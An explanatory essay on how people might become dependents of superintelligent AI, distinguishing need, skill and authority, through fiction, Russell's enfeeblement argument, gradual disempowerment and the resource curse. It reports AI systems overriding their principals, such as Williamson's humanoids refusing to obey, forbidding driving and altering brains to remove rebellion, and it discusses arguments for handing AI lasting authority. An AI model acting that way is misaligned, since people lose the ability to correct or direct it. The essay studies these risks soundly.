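# Becoming dependents of superintelligent machines: the arguments, and how to tell disempowerment from benign automation

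## What the scenario is

Comfortable dependence is a possible future in which people go on living, perhaps very well, while machines far more capable than humans run everything and people cannot take back control. The idea is older than the computer, and people have described it both as a warning and as a promise. It is now part of the debate over artificial intelligence (AI), along with the better-known fears of human extinction and machine revolt, but unlike them it does not require anyone to be physically harmed.

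An ordinary day in this scenario might begin with a woman of fifty waking in a warm flat and eating a breakfast chosen to suit the blood test her bed ran overnight. She has never had a job. Her monthly income has risen every year, but she does not know what sets it. Her son's lessons have changed since yesterday and, as usual, they have improved. In the afternoon, the town council, of which she is a member, chooses a colour for the new tram shelters. Another member proposes reopening the old road over the hill. The system that runs the region's transport replies within a second, politely and with good reasons, that the road will stay shut. Nobody in the room could run the trams for even an afternoon, or knows of an office, court or ballot that could reverse the decision.

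A machine that could run such a region would be a superintelligence, an AI that outperforms the best humans at nearly every kind of thinking, including planning, persuasion and government. This definition is stricter than current American usage. Pearl (2026) recounts in *Elon Musk Fully Surrenders to Trump on ‘Super Intelligence’* that President Trump signed an executive order in late September 2026 renaming all artificial intelligence "Super Intelligence", which extends the term to products already on sale. Superintelligence in the strict sense does not exist yet, but AI is getting closer to it fast. Anthropic's AI model Claude wrote over 90% of the company's codebase in September and is speeding up the development of its successor, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026). In the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back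 against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reports that breakthroughs in mathematics and reasoning have convinced insiders that superintelligence is imminent.

### Need, ability and authority

The councillors have three different problems, which discussions of AI tend to treat as one. First, their town depends on the machines. If the machines stopped, the trams would stop too, and before long so would the food supply. Second, the townspeople have lost the ability to do the machines' work, so they would be helpless even with time and tools. Third, they have lost authority, since no rule or office lets them overrule the machines' decisions.

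Each of these can occur without the others. A hospital depends on the electricity grid, but engineers know how to repair the grid and a government can give its operators orders. Many drivers can no longer cross an unfamiliar city with a paper map, but most would only arrive late without satellite navigation, and they can ignore its directions whenever they like. A court can appoint a guardian to sign an adult's cheques, and the bank will then refuse his own signature even if he is able to manage his money and needs no help.

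The oldest story still cited on this subject is about people coming to need their machines. In *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, in June 1863, Samuel Butler applied the new theory of evolution to watches and steam engines. He argued that machines were improving far faster than animals or plants and would, over ages, surpass their makers. Man would then be to the machine "what the horse and the dog are to man", and probably better off than in his wild state. The letter is satire, but it makes a serious argument. People in it tend the engines because they need them to keep running, without any machine ordering them to, and more people spend their lives this way every day. Butler, who signed himself "Cellarius", proposed destroying every machine at once, and added that if anyone thought this impossible, the servitude had already begun. As Osborne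 notes in *In New Zealand, the young Samuel Butler suggests the Darwinian rise*, the letter became a chapter of Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872). The novel depicts a country that has followed his proposal.

Butler expected machines to treat people kindly because they would need people to feed them, repair them and above all build more of them, so each would depend on the other. He thought this would hold only until machines could reproduce by themselves, a day he considered very remote. An AI that writes most of its maker's code brings that day closer. It also reduces what later writers call leverage, the influence people have because others need something from them.

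In E. M. Forster's *The Machine Stops* (1909), people lose the ability to repair the machine that keeps them alive. They live underground, each alone in a hexagonal room. Vashti, the main character, has buttons for food, hot baths, music and literature. She gives ten-minute lectures to audiences she never meets, and she kisses the manual that tells her which button to press. In theory, humans still control the Machine through a Central Committee. But everyone who understood the whole design died long ago, their successors each know only a part of it, and an automatic Mending Apparatus does the repairs. When the music develops a fault, the bathwater starts to stink and beds fail to appear, the committee in charge of repairs admits that the Mending Apparatus itself needs mending, and the inhabitants of Sumatra are asked to familiarise themselves with the central power station in France.

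The city dies when its light and air fail because no one can make the repair, even though no one forbids it. Forster's story is not a pure case of dependence, since the Machine also refuses requests (including Vashti's for euthanasia) and dissenters risk "Homelessness", or expulsion to the surface. But the city would still have died if the Machine had been perfectly obedient.

In Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (Astounding Science Fiction, July 1947), people lose authority first, while they can still manage without the machines. A small-town salesman named Underhill finds that his new competitors are sleek black robots called humanoids, which follow a Prime Directive, "to serve and obey, and guard men from harm". Underhill can drive, keep accounts and mend a screen door, and his town managed without humanoids the week before, but none of this helps him. When he says he would rather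 run his own business, a humanoid tells him "You have no choice, really". After he runs a stop light, another explains that driving is much too dangerous for human beings and that every car will soon have a humanoid driver. The humanoids take over property by having people sign it over. They offer each household a free trial, which they expect will make most people glad to sign.

Underhill's lodger, Sledge, invented the humanoids, and the two men build a device to switch off the Directive, but it fails. According to Writing Atlas' *With Folded Hands*, the humanoids at the end press medical treatment on Sledge, then say that a brain tumour had made him imagine he was their creator. According to Troynovant's *Perfect Servants*, the humanoids operate on people's brains to remove the impulse to rebel, and even the memory of rebelling. Kirkus Reviews, in its review of *The Humanoids*, describes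 the regime as a ban on anything dangerous, exciting or new.

The passage about driving is still relevant. Mills reports that people who favour giving more decisions to AI now use the self-driving car as their example, arguing that once statistics show it is safer, it makes sense for people to drive far less, if at all. The humanoids would agree, but it matters who decides whether people drive at all. People who choose to stop driving because the cars are safer have become dependent, and in time they may forget how to drive, but unlike Underhill, they can still vote to ban the cars.

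### Alignment and disempowerment

Alignment is the match between what an AI system pursues and what the people it serves want or would endorse. The humanoids' failure of alignment is instructive because they have no hidden purposes. They tirelessly pursue human safety and happiness, following the wording their maker gave them, and the result horrifies him. Troynovant compares the Prime Directive with Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, under which a robot must obey people unless doing so would conflict with keeping them from harm. A robot with such a rule will rarely obey anyone if it sees harm in nearly everything people ask for.

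Better alignment would fix much of this. If the humanoids understood human wishes perfectly, including the wish to take risks, Underhill would get his car back and be happier, but he still could not overrule a humanoid that stopped following his wishes. Conversely, a badly aligned machine may do plenty of damage, but people keep their authority over it as long as they can switch it off. Whether a machine is well aligned and whether people can overrule it are therefore separate questions.

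Disempowerment means that people lose effective influence over what happens to them and to their society, whether or not they suffer in other ways. Losing authority is disempowerment in itself. Dependence and lost ability can also disempower people, even if they keep every legal power. For example, a council may have the right to shut down the trams but be unable to use it in practice, because it employs nobody who could run a replacement or knows that the town would go hungry within a week.

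A public dispute in November 2026 concerned these distinctions. Mills reported that many people at Anthropic think humans should give up some of their decisions to superintelligent machines. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, replied the same day. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* that he opposes handing governance to AI but finds it clearly desirable in many cases to let AI drive a car, design a cancer drug or write software from end to end. In the terms used here, he accepts a good deal of dependence but rejects the loss of authority. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought the original charge uncharitable. He writes in *Being Against Handoverism* (Mowshowitz, 2026) that AI will of course hold some decision-making power, and that Claude was exercising some in his own coding session as he typed.

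It is less clear whether this distinction will last. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, observes that the industry finds it increasingly difficult to separate machines governing people from machines doing more of people's work, analysis and decision-making. Much of governing consists of analysis. If a minister signs whatever the system recommends because no one in the ministry can check it, the minister still has the authority to decide but can no longer use it in practice.

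### Neighbouring fears

In this scenario, people live well but depend on machines and cannot get out. Machines might bring this about without violence, as the humanoids do with a brochure and a free trial, or they might seize power by force and keep people in comfort afterwards. The scenario differs from extinction because people survive, although philosophers disagree about how much better survival on these terms would be.

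People most easily confuse disempowerment with mass unemployment. If nobody in a country worked, but citizens owned the machines, elected the government and could change the rules, they might be bored but would still hold power, just as pensioners keep the vote when they retire. It is harder to say whether they would keep that power, because work is one of the reasons employers and governments listen to people.

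### Children, pets and passengers

Many people encounter the scenario as an image before they hear any argument for it, and Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX and Tesla, has supplied several. Mills noted in November 2026 that Musk had recently repeated a view he has held for more than a decade, that with superintelligence the human race will become "like pet Labradors". Musk has also backed technology to amplify the human brain with machine computation, so that people keep an advantage. In July he told The Economist, in *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), that he expected an "age of amazing abundance" and that humans would no longer be in control in ten years. The News International reported his advice that month under the headline *Musk says 'enjoy the ride' on AI, hours before control crisis* (2026).

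These comparisons differ in whether the dependence ends. The Labrador is in the same position as Butler's horse and dog. Its owner feeds it and may love it, but it will never take over the house, and over generations breeders shape it to suit people like the owner. A child also lives under someone wiser, but good parents work to make their authority unnecessary by the time the child grows up. Musk has also reversed this image, with humans as the parents. According to *‘It will inherit your thoughts’* (Hong, 2026), he told SpaceX employees in August that they would be the "parents" of Grok, an AI model that trains on the company's data. Under that comparison, the employees are in charge only until Grok grows up.

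A passenger cannot fly the plane and is not allowed in the cockpit, but he chose the destination and gets off there. Of the three images, this is the closest to benign automation, in which machines take over tasks while people keep the ability and the authority to direct, refuse or replace them. Anyone who uses one of these images takes a position on whether people could ever regain control, usually without arguing for it.

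### Five views

There are five main views of this future. Those who fear enfeeblement hold that people who leave everything to machines will lose the skill, and then the will, to run their own world. Others worry that states and companies that no longer need people's work, taxes or military service may stop serving them, a process known as gradual disempowerment. Supporters of handover, which means deliberately giving an AI lasting authority over the direction of society, argue that a wise and benevolent machine would govern better than people do, and that refusing its rule would cost lives. Defenders of self-rule answer that even a machine that never made a mistake would be no substitute for governing oneself. Sceptics of the whole picture regard AI as familiar automation, which people will absorb and direct as they did earlier machines.

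## The view that people will lose the ability to run their own world

Enfeeblement is the loss of the skills, knowledge and will to run things. It can happen without a hostile machine or a seizure of power, if people stop learning what they no longer have to know. The name and the standard argument come from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of a leading AI textbook.

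### Learning civilisation afresh

Knowledge is lost when the people who hold it die, unless others have learned it. Russell (2019) points out in *Human Compatible* that knowledge on paper does nothing until it reaches another mind. Civilisation has therefore survived only because each generation has learned it again. Russell estimates that more than one hundred billion people have ever lived and that they have spent about one trillion person-years on learning and teaching, or roughly ten years each. That figure is rough, but human children certainly depend on others for a long time. Chimpanzees produce as much food as they eat by the age of seven, whereas humans need at least fifteen years even in foraging societies, according to the psychologist Alison Gopnik (2023), in *Caregiving in Philosophy, Biology & Political Economy*.

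Russell thinks people have put in the effort of learning because they had to, and he doubts that curiosity alone would keep them learning. In 80,000 Hours' *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe and a new approach*, a podcast interview, he says that scientific curiosity is a product of thousands of years of culture, and that a child who survived alone in the woods would not even speak. He argues that societies reward learning with grades, honours and Nobel Prizes mostly because they would fall apart without competent people. Once machines can act on knowledge as well as store it, which libraries cannot do, that reason disappears. He expects the culture of learning to decay as a result, perhaps "very rapidly", unless people take steps to keep it.

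In the last step of the argument, Russell writes that the process would be "very hard to reverse" and that a trillion years of learning would, in a real sense, be lost. He sets no deadline for reversing it, but his premises suggest one, since a single generation that learned nothing would leave the next without human teachers. He compares people in that future to the passengers in the animated film *WALL-E*, who live on an endless cruise aboard a ship run by machines.

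### The operator who only watches

The same thing can happen within a single job. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) considered industrial plants that are run by a computer while a human operator watches and takes over if something goes wrong. Drawing on earlier studies, she noted that an experienced operator changes a plant's output smoothly, with very few adjustments, while a novice makes it swing back and forth around the target. This skill fades without use, so an expert who has spent years watching may have become a novice again. He takes the controls only when something has already gone wrong, which is when he needs more skill than usual. He also lacks a feel for what the plant has been doing. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes came in fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get this feel.

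The supervisors Bainbridge knew of could cope because many had once run such plants by hand. She warned that later generations could not be expected to have their skills. Lessons would not replace that experience, because people understand and remember such knowledge only if they use it and see what happens.

Even watching is hard. However motivated they are, people cannot effectively monitor a display for more than about half an hour when little happens on it, and an operator who has to keep a log can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The company installed the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, so if he disagrees with it, he has no good way to tell which of them is wrong. Bainbridge concludes that his task is impossible. *AI and the ironies of automation*, a software engineer's blog post, applies her observations to people who supervise AI agents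 doing office work.

Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for a short period in every shift, or giving them practice on simulators, although simulators can't reproduce faults that nobody has foreseen. Operators of the best automated systems may therefore need the most training, because those systems fail so rarely that operators get no practice at work. A company may pay for this training if a failure could cause an explosion. But her argument assumes that a person must step in when the machine fails. If superintelligent machines could repair themselves and one another, people's skills would still fade, but it would be less clear what harm this did.

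### A loss that nobody chose

Suppose a nineteen-year-old woman is deciding whether to spend eight years training as a water engineer, in a country where machines already design and run the waterworks better than any engineer could. If she does something else, nobody's water gets worse. Her choice also makes almost no difference to whether people could run the waterworks themselves, because that takes hundreds of people, and if thousands of others train, they can manage without her. So she sensibly spends the eight years on something she likes better. Everyone else reasons the same way, and the country ends up with no water engineers.

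Russell calls this a tragedy of the commons, in which people use up something they share because each person's part in the loss seems negligible. Here, the shared resource is the population's ability to run things if it had to. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) classes enfeeblement as a systemic risk because it arises from the way many people and institutions use AI, and can happen even if no single system behaves badly.

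Laziness may not be the main reason people lose the ability to run their own world, though Russell blames "myopic, lazy humans". Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present during the night shift, because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual. Those operators wanted to use their skills, and their employer stopped them. Competition can likewise stop employers from keeping their staff in practice. A hospital that lets its surgeons operate to maintain their skills will lose patients to one that leaves everything to better machines. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) expect that those who give in to the pressure to replace people will eventually displace those who resist it.

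Governments can prevent some of this loss of skill. They pay soldiers to train for wars that everyone hopes to avoid, and they could sensibly pay a few thousand people to keep learning how the water system works in case it breaks down. Everyone else would remain as helpless as before, although critics of the enfeeblement argument reply that most people already depend on specialists they could not replace.

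### Could the machines teach it back?

In Russell's future the knowledge still exists, so people could ask the machines to teach it to them again. A superintelligence would presumably be the best teacher people have ever had. It could meet Bainbridge's objection to classroom lessons by supervising people as they practiced on the real waterworks, while keeping the water clean. Relearning everything might take decades, but nobody would need to hurry. The loss would be permanent only if something prevented these lessons.

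A breakdown would stop people from relearning the skills they need, because the machines are also their teachers, and a town without water cannot wait for its children to qualify as engineers. Forster's underground city dies in roughly this way. But this applies only to failures so widespread that no other machine can help. The machines, or the companies that own them, might also refuse to teach. People would then have a more urgent problem than ignorance, though their ignorance would make it harder to do without the machines.

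Russell's case would be stronger if he added that machines that run a civilisation for a century will probably rebuild it too, perhaps in ways that no human can follow. People who relearned the engineering of 2026 would then be unable to run the waterworks, because the systems they had studied would have been replaced. Bainbridge described a smaller version of this problem. She wrote that if an operator has to check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer must make them by methods and at a speed that the operator can follow, even if this is less efficient. A society that wanted to be able to take back control would have to accept the same restriction in everything it might need to run, which would make it poorer.

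Russell relies mainly on the idea that people would not ask to be taught. This is the weakest part of his argument, because people do go on learning things that machines do better. Chess, for example, is still popular long after computers overtook the best players. But people play chess because they enjoy it, and fewer would probably learn sewage treatment for that reason. Experiments can measure how much skill individuals lose when they rely on AI, but they can't easily show whether a whole society would lose the wish to learn.

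### Losing the capacity to care

The Berkeley philosopher B. Scot Rousse revises the argument in *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI* (2026). He argues that the gravest loss would be the capacity to care, with lost knowledge second. To care about something, in his sense, is to find that it matters and get involved in looking after it, rather than to feel affection for it. He treats caring as a set of four skills that people keep only by practising them.

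The first skill is receptivity, the capacity to be struck by something before working out whether it is useful, as people are when they fall in love. Rousse thinks dating apps and online shops work against it by offering a menu arranged in advance. The second is linguistic articulation, which means turning a vague sense that something is wrong into words that other people can use. The phrase "sexual harassment", for example, gave women a name for what was happening to them at work. Rousse fears that people who let AI draft their messages and arguments will lose the habit of finding such words. The third is commitment under uncertainty, the courage to take on a project or a relationship without guarantees. People have little chance to exercise it when a system always recommends the best option. The last is coordination, which consists of making requests and promises, holding one another to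 them, and repairing things when someone lets the others down. AI agents that handle everyone's scheduling and management would take over much of this.

People would also need these skills to ask to be taught again. Somebody would have to be bothered that no human understands the waterworks, find words that made others uneasy too, commit years to study that might come to nothing, and organise enough people to make it worthwhile. If Rousse is right, a population could have a perfect teacher available and never start learning.

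His argument is conceptual, and he doesn't measure whether any of the four skills is declining. His own examples suggest that people don't easily stop caring. He points out that caring is morally neutral, since drug cartels care about their business as much as Médecins Sans Frontières cares about its work. If machines take over one concern, people may move on to another, as many pensioners do. For Russell's argument, however, it would be enough if people stopped caring about public affairs. The woman in the warm flat may love her son and her garden and still never wonder who decides about the road over the hill.

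### Help that ends and help that continues

Rousse wants designers to move "from catering to caring" by building systems that strengthen these skills instead of giving people whatever they want. He takes the idea partly from work on how people look after one another. As Gopnik describes it, a parent turns a creature who cannot make its own decisions into one who can. A carpenter can sell customers what they want, but part of a teacher's or therapist's job is to help people form desires of their own, which may be very different from the teacher's. This kind of help requires sacrifice. Among foragers, older hunters teach the young even though they bring home less food as a result, while the strongest hunters go off alone and catch more.

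Christian (2025), in *Computational Frameworks for Human Care*, holds that true care must foster independence, empowering people to care for each other and "to no longer need care". Care of the dying cannot fully meet this condition, though he thinks it keeps something of the same spirit. His example of care that spoils people is Ray Bradbury's story "The Veldt" (1950), about a family whose house cooks for them, rocks them to sleep and ties their shoes. The father has removed the automatic picture painter so that his son will learn to paint. The boy resents this because he only wants to look, listen and smell.

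A machine can spoil people by faithfully following their wishes. Christian describes AI systems that infer what someone wants from what they do, and notes that such a system would enable a compulsive gambler. Russell's proposal for safe AI faces the same difficulty. He wants machines that aim only to satisfy human preferences and learn those preferences mainly from human behaviour. He tells 80,000 Hours that a well-designed machine would sometimes refuse to help, as a parent eventually stops tying a child's shoelaces, because people do not want to be enfeebled in the long run. But after a few decades of excellent service, people's behaviour might show very little wish to do things for themselves, and a machine that learned from that behaviour would have less and less reason to refuse.

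Christian lists other grounds on which a carer might say no: it may have preferences of its own, expect the person to be grateful later, side with the higher of the person's conflicting wishes, or rely on a view of what is good for people whatever they want. Any of these could justify a machine in making people learn, but each also lets it overrule them, and Williamson's humanoids would have accepted the last one. A good parent differs from a humanoid in that the parent's refusals prepare the child to manage alone.

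Companies have little reason to sell help that gradually makes itself unnecessary. Huxiu's *AI或制造'普遍巨婴时代'* (2026), a Chinese essay whose title warns of an age of "giant babies", cites the psychoanalyst Donald Winnicott's idea that good help gradually withdraws as a child grows. It argues that companies charging for AI by use or subscription have no motive to let their users "graduate". A product that left users to do a task themselves would also have to compete with products that did it well for them.

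Russell concludes that the solution is cultural, not technical. He calls for a movement that would teach people to value autonomy and ability over self-indulgence, a modern, cultural version of ancient Sparta's military ethos. Sparta is weak evidence that people will keep up demanding skills they don't need. Its citizens did so while a subject people, the helots, farmed the land for them, but partly because they feared a helot revolt. Russell also admits that his remedy would mean engineering human preferences on a global scale, perhaps with the help of superintelligent machines. If so, the effort to reduce people's dependence on machines would itself depend on machines.

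Russell takes some comfort that people, unlike children with their parents, could presumably switch off a machine, but this holds only while they can live without it. This also matters for the debate about handover. In *Handing over humanity*, Ruxandra Teslo (2026) quotes an AI developer at one of the big laboratories who sees no option after superintelligence except rule by a machine, which he hopes will be benevolent. People who could still run their own world might at least make such an arrangement on a trial basis. If Russell is right about what happens to unused knowledge, their grandchildren could have the legal right to end the trial but not know how to manage afterwards.

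## The view that institutions stop serving people they do not need

People could keep all their skills and still lose their influence if nobody in power needed those skills. A water engineer's threat to resign matters only while the waterworks needs engineers. Some writers believe that governments and companies do much of what they do for ordinary people because of this kind of influence, called leverage. The main text for this view is *Gradual Disempowerment*, which Kulveit and colleagues published in January 2025. A version titled *Position* appeared later that year at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. In October 2026, CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* presented the idea to a general audience as a scenario that "may be the hardest to stop".

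### Votes and usefulness

Kulveit and colleagues give two reasons why economies, states and cultures provide roughly what people want. People have some explicit control, because they can vote, go to court or shop elsewhere. Institutions also depend on human labour and thought, so they work badly if they treat people too badly. A king who starves his peasants soon has no harvest, and conscripts may refuse to fire on a crowd that includes their cousins. Kulveit and colleagues call this second influence implicit alignment. Nobody designed it, and it is hard to tell how much effect it has because no society has ever existed without it.

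If AI does the work and the thinking, institutions no longer need people, and implicit alignment disappears. The authors expect explicit control to weaken too, because AI will replace many of the officials who carry out the public's decisions, and those who remain will struggle to follow what the machines do. Where institutions already reward things that harm people, AI systems will pursue those rewards more efficiently than people did. Loss of human influence in one part of society then spreads to others, until people can neither command resources nor affect events. The authors regard this outcome as an existential catastrophe.

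Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, stresses that this can happen without the machines being misaligned, disobeying anyone or conspiring. A firm replaces its accountants with AI because a rival has done so, and the AI keeps the books exactly as the firm asks. A ministry does the same with its inspectors. Each decision makes sense to whoever takes it, as does the choice not to train as a water engineer. Aligning each AI with its own user would therefore not be enough to prevent the process. Benjamin Todd, in a summary of the paper that Mowshowitz cites, thought it might take five to ten years.

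### Economy, state and culture

Most people influence the economy by working and by spending their wages. They can quit their jobs, and their purchases help decide what is worth making. Kulveit and colleagues describe a future in which labour's share of national income falls towards zero. In a simplified model in their paper, pay rises at first and then collapses before automation is complete, so several years of good pay rises would not show that the danger had passed.

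On this view, disempowerment could be relative or absolute. In relative disempowerment, people depend on dividends, benefits or a basic income and live at least as well as they do now, but almost all economic activity may consist of machines supplying other machines. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outcompete people for land, energy and raw materials, and people struggle to afford necessities even though the economy is rich. Some things might still be cheap, including virtual worlds and drugs that produce pleasant moods.

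States have needed their citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. On this view, which follows the sociologist Charles Tilly, that need pushed states to become more responsive. Governments that wanted skilled workers and motivated soldiers built schools and extended political rights. In South Korea and Taiwan, authoritarian governments provided schooling that helped bring about democracy two generations later. A state funded by taxes on AI companies has less reason to educate its citizens.

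Automating the police and army would also give a government less reason to fear being overthrown. A government today cannot antagonise these forces too much, because they might overthrow it or stand aside while others do, and individual officers can refuse an order. Automated forces would remove both restraints, and automated surveillance might let a government stop a protest before it began. AI systems could also draft and interpret laws so complicated that citizens would need another AI to understand them. Elections might continue while politicians ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to word them and what the existing law is.

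The argument about culture is less familiar. Recipes, religions and ideologies have always spread from person to person, so an idea that ruined the people who held it tended to die out with them. This limits such ideas only loosely, as the history of harmful ideologies shows. If AI systems make, pass on and consume culture themselves, an idea could spread without doing people any good, or without any human believers.

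The paper's early example is Sydney, an emotionally volatile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users' posted conversations with Sydney and newspaper articles about it became training data for later models. A few lines of prompting then brought out a similar character in Llama 3.1 405B, a model from a different company. This is weak evidence for a culture that no longer needs people, since Sydney spread because people found it fascinating. The paper's comparison with Indigenous peoples in North America is more persuasive. Indigenous artists have better tools and larger audiences than ever, and in some ways their cultures are more vibrant, but the states around them still marginalize those cultures.

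### Repairs that move the problem

Using one part of society to correct another can move the problem instead of solving it, which Kulveit and colleagues call a shifted burden. For example, citizens who lose their jobs might vote for a basic income to replace their wages. They would then depend for income on a government that no longer lived on their taxes. The economy would serve people only as long as the state made it do so, and the state would have less incentive to do that.

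They see the same difficulty when voters ask the government to protect them from manipulative AI media, because this gives the government power over what voters read and hear. If voters instead take more direct control of the government, its decisions depend more heavily on whatever shapes their opinions, which may be the same media. Companies that profit from replacing people can also spend those profits on lobbying and advertising to influence the law and public attitudes, as the tobacco industry did for decades.

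The tobacco example also supports the opposite view, however, because many governments eventually restricted smoking and public attitudes changed. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes the links between economy, state and culture as neutral with respect to human values. If so, a healthy state can improve an unhealthy economy as easily as an unhealthy economy can damage a healthy state. The paper's pessimism has to come from another claim, that competition pushes all three in the same direction at once. Countries that keep people involved risk falling behind their rivals, just as companies do.

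### A budget with and without workers

An example with invented figures shows what a government loses by ignoring its citizens, and how automation could change this. A government collects 100 billion crowns a year, of which 80 billion comes from wages, through taxes on earnings and on what workers buy. It wants to close the regional hospitals, which cost 5 billion. The citizens threaten to strike, work less or emigrate, which would cut the revenue from wages by a quarter, or 20 billion.

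| Invented figures, billions of crowns a year | Before automation | After automation |
|---|---|---|
| Total revenue | 100 | 200 |
| Revenue from wages | 80 | 10 |
| Revenue from company profits | 20 | 190 |
| Saving from closing the hospitals | 5 | 5 |
| Revenue lost to the protest | 20 | 2.5 |
| Government's net gain from ignoring the protest | −15 | +2.5 |

Before automation, the protest costs a fifth of the budget, so the government keeps the hospitals open even if it cares nothing for anyone's health. After automation, the same protest costs a little over 1% of the budget, and the government gains by ignoring it. The real change is probably larger than in this example, because a general strike would once have hurt company profits too but would hardly affect a company run by machines. The same is true of investment in people. A school programme that costs 6 billion and raises wages by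 a tenth would bring in 8 billion before automation and only 1 billion after it.

But the hospitals now take 2.5% of the budget instead of 5%, so a government that wanted to keep them for any other reason could do so more easily. The table also leaves out elections. If ministers would lose their jobs for closing the hospitals, they would keep them open in either case. Automation removes the financial reason to serve people, and whether the government continues to serve them depends on how well votes and goodwill work without that reason.

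### The intelligence curse

Political scientists use the term "rentier states" for states that live on money few of their citizens help to earn. Most of these states sell oil. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) argues that AI will put every government and large company in a similar position. In this account, powerful organisations look after people because people bring in taxes or profits and can affect who stays in power, through votes or credible threats. On this view, technology companies pay their programmers and do their laundry because they need them, and will stop doing both when that need ends.

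Drago and Laine expect companies to replace workers from the bottom up. A company first hires fewer juniors, then dismisses them, and then does the same with each layer of management. In the last stage, which they admit is the most speculative, some boards find that the company does better without a human chief executive. Replacing workers with AI would also close the main route by which outsiders gain power. At present, rich people who want results have to find talented people, who are rare, hard to recognise and often unwilling to work for money alone. An AI has none of these drawbacks, and its owner can copy it. People who already own a lot of capital would therefore keep their advantage, and their descendants might owe their rank to a relative who once worked at OpenAI.

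A common objection is that parents will always want human teachers. Drago and Laine reply that even if they do, nobody with money will have a reason to fund schools. But parents who can vote may be able to make the government fund schools, so Drago and Laine's argument, like the invented budget example, depends on whether voters keep real power.

As a warning sign, Drago and Laine write that the curse will be taking hold when most countries' revenues look more like those of states that rely on oil or mining. Oil provides about 30% of state revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia, and mining provides about a third in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. By contrast, corporate taxes made up 11.5% of the revenue of the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, in 2022. But the source of a government's money clearly does not determine how it treats people. Norway and Congo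 have almost the same share, yet Norwegians are among the richest people in the world, while an estimated 73.5% of Congolese lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024.

### What oil has done to governments

Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, tested the claim that oil makes countries less democratic, which until then had rested mostly on case studies of the Middle East. He used data on 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and scored each country's democracy from 0 to 10. Higher oil exports, as a share of the economy, predicted a lower score five years later, after allowing for income, religion, OECD membership and the country's earlier score. A country as reliant on oil as Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait in 1995 would lose about 1.5 points because of it. Exports of other minerals had a similar effect, but exports of food and other farm products did not. This fits the idea of leverage well,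 because farming employs far more people than mining for the same value of exports, and most of the money from farm exports goes to private producers.

Ross's evidence on why oil has this effect is weaker. Governments that relied more on ordinary taxes did tend to be more democratic, but allowing for this reduced the estimated effect of oil by only 17%, and the link with taxes faded within two or three years. Ross also quotes the Middle East specialist John Waterbury, who found little evidence that taxation there led people to demand accountability. Oil exporters spent more on their armed forces, which is consistent with repression, but they did not have a larger share of their workers in the military.

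Ross's measure of taxation combines taxes on wages with taxes on company profits. A state that lived entirely on taxes from AI companies would therefore count as tax-funded in his data, even if none of its citizens had a job. The leverage argument requires that governments need to tax people in particular, and his result can't show whether they do.

A more basic problem is that oil countries may differ from others in ways unrelated to oil. Researchers can deal with this by comparing each country only with itself at other times, a method called country fixed effects. Ross reports in a footnote that when he did this, the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, applied the method to records going back to 1800, which included many more years when countries found oil or ran out of it. They concluded that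 there was no evidence of a resource curse and that earlier studies had mistaken the effects of other differences between countries for the effect of oil.

In *The Big Oil Change*, Andersen and Ross (2012) argued in reply that two centuries should not be treated as a single period. Until the 1970s, foreign companies took much of the income from oil in developing countries. Governments then gained control of it, and Andersen and Ross find that oil has hindered moves to democracy only since about 1980. If they are right, oil does little harm to democracy until a government can fund itself from the proceeds, as the leverage argument implies.

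In *Politics of the resource curse*, a later review of the field, Ross maintains that oil helps authoritarian governments survive, but he also describes many unresolved puzzles that will need new data. Latin America is one exception. According to *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?*, the political scientist Thad Dunning found that its oil-rich countries have been more democratic than their neighbours on average, and that its dictatorships were more likely to become democracies if they had oil. Overall, the evidence suggests that income of this kind can help rulers ignore their people, particularly in recent decades, but often doesn't.

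### Norway, Oman and an automated economy

Norway is a counterexample. Its oil fund holds over $1.7 trillion, more than $300,000 for each citizen, and its people have benefited directly. Drago and Laine attribute this to good government. They quote Steinar Holden, an economist who has advised Norway's finance ministry, who notes that when Norway found oil it had been a stable democracy since 1905, with honest officials, working courts and a press that scrutinised them. They also cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not.

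This should encourage rich democracies that expect to live on income from AI. Ross's model gives a similar result. In his example, a country of twenty million people starts to export $10 billion of oil a year. It loses 0.93 points on the democracy scale if its average income was $800, but only 0.16 if its average income was $8,000. Ross finds no visible harm to democracy in Norway, Britain or the United States.

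However, the same oilfield is a smaller part of a richer country's economy, so that country still needs most of its workers. Norway gets about 70% of its state revenue from sources other than oil, and Norwegians have jobs. Its history shows that voters can control an enormous income they did not earn, but not that they could do so if nobody needed them for anything. Oil also could not do the work of Norway's judges, officials and journalists. AI could, and would then change the institutions that kept the oil money under control.

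Drago and Laine give two further reasons to expect AI to be worse than oil. An oil state still needs people to staff its army and ministries, and its rulers know that the oil may run out, so they have some reason to develop other industries. Neither restraint would apply to a state with capable AI and robots. But AI could be less harmful than oil in another respect, because oil states sell mainly to foreigners, while an AI company that wants customers at home needs people there to have money. Drago and Laine think companies and states could eventually trade mostly with one another, but this would take time, which voters could use to protect themselves.

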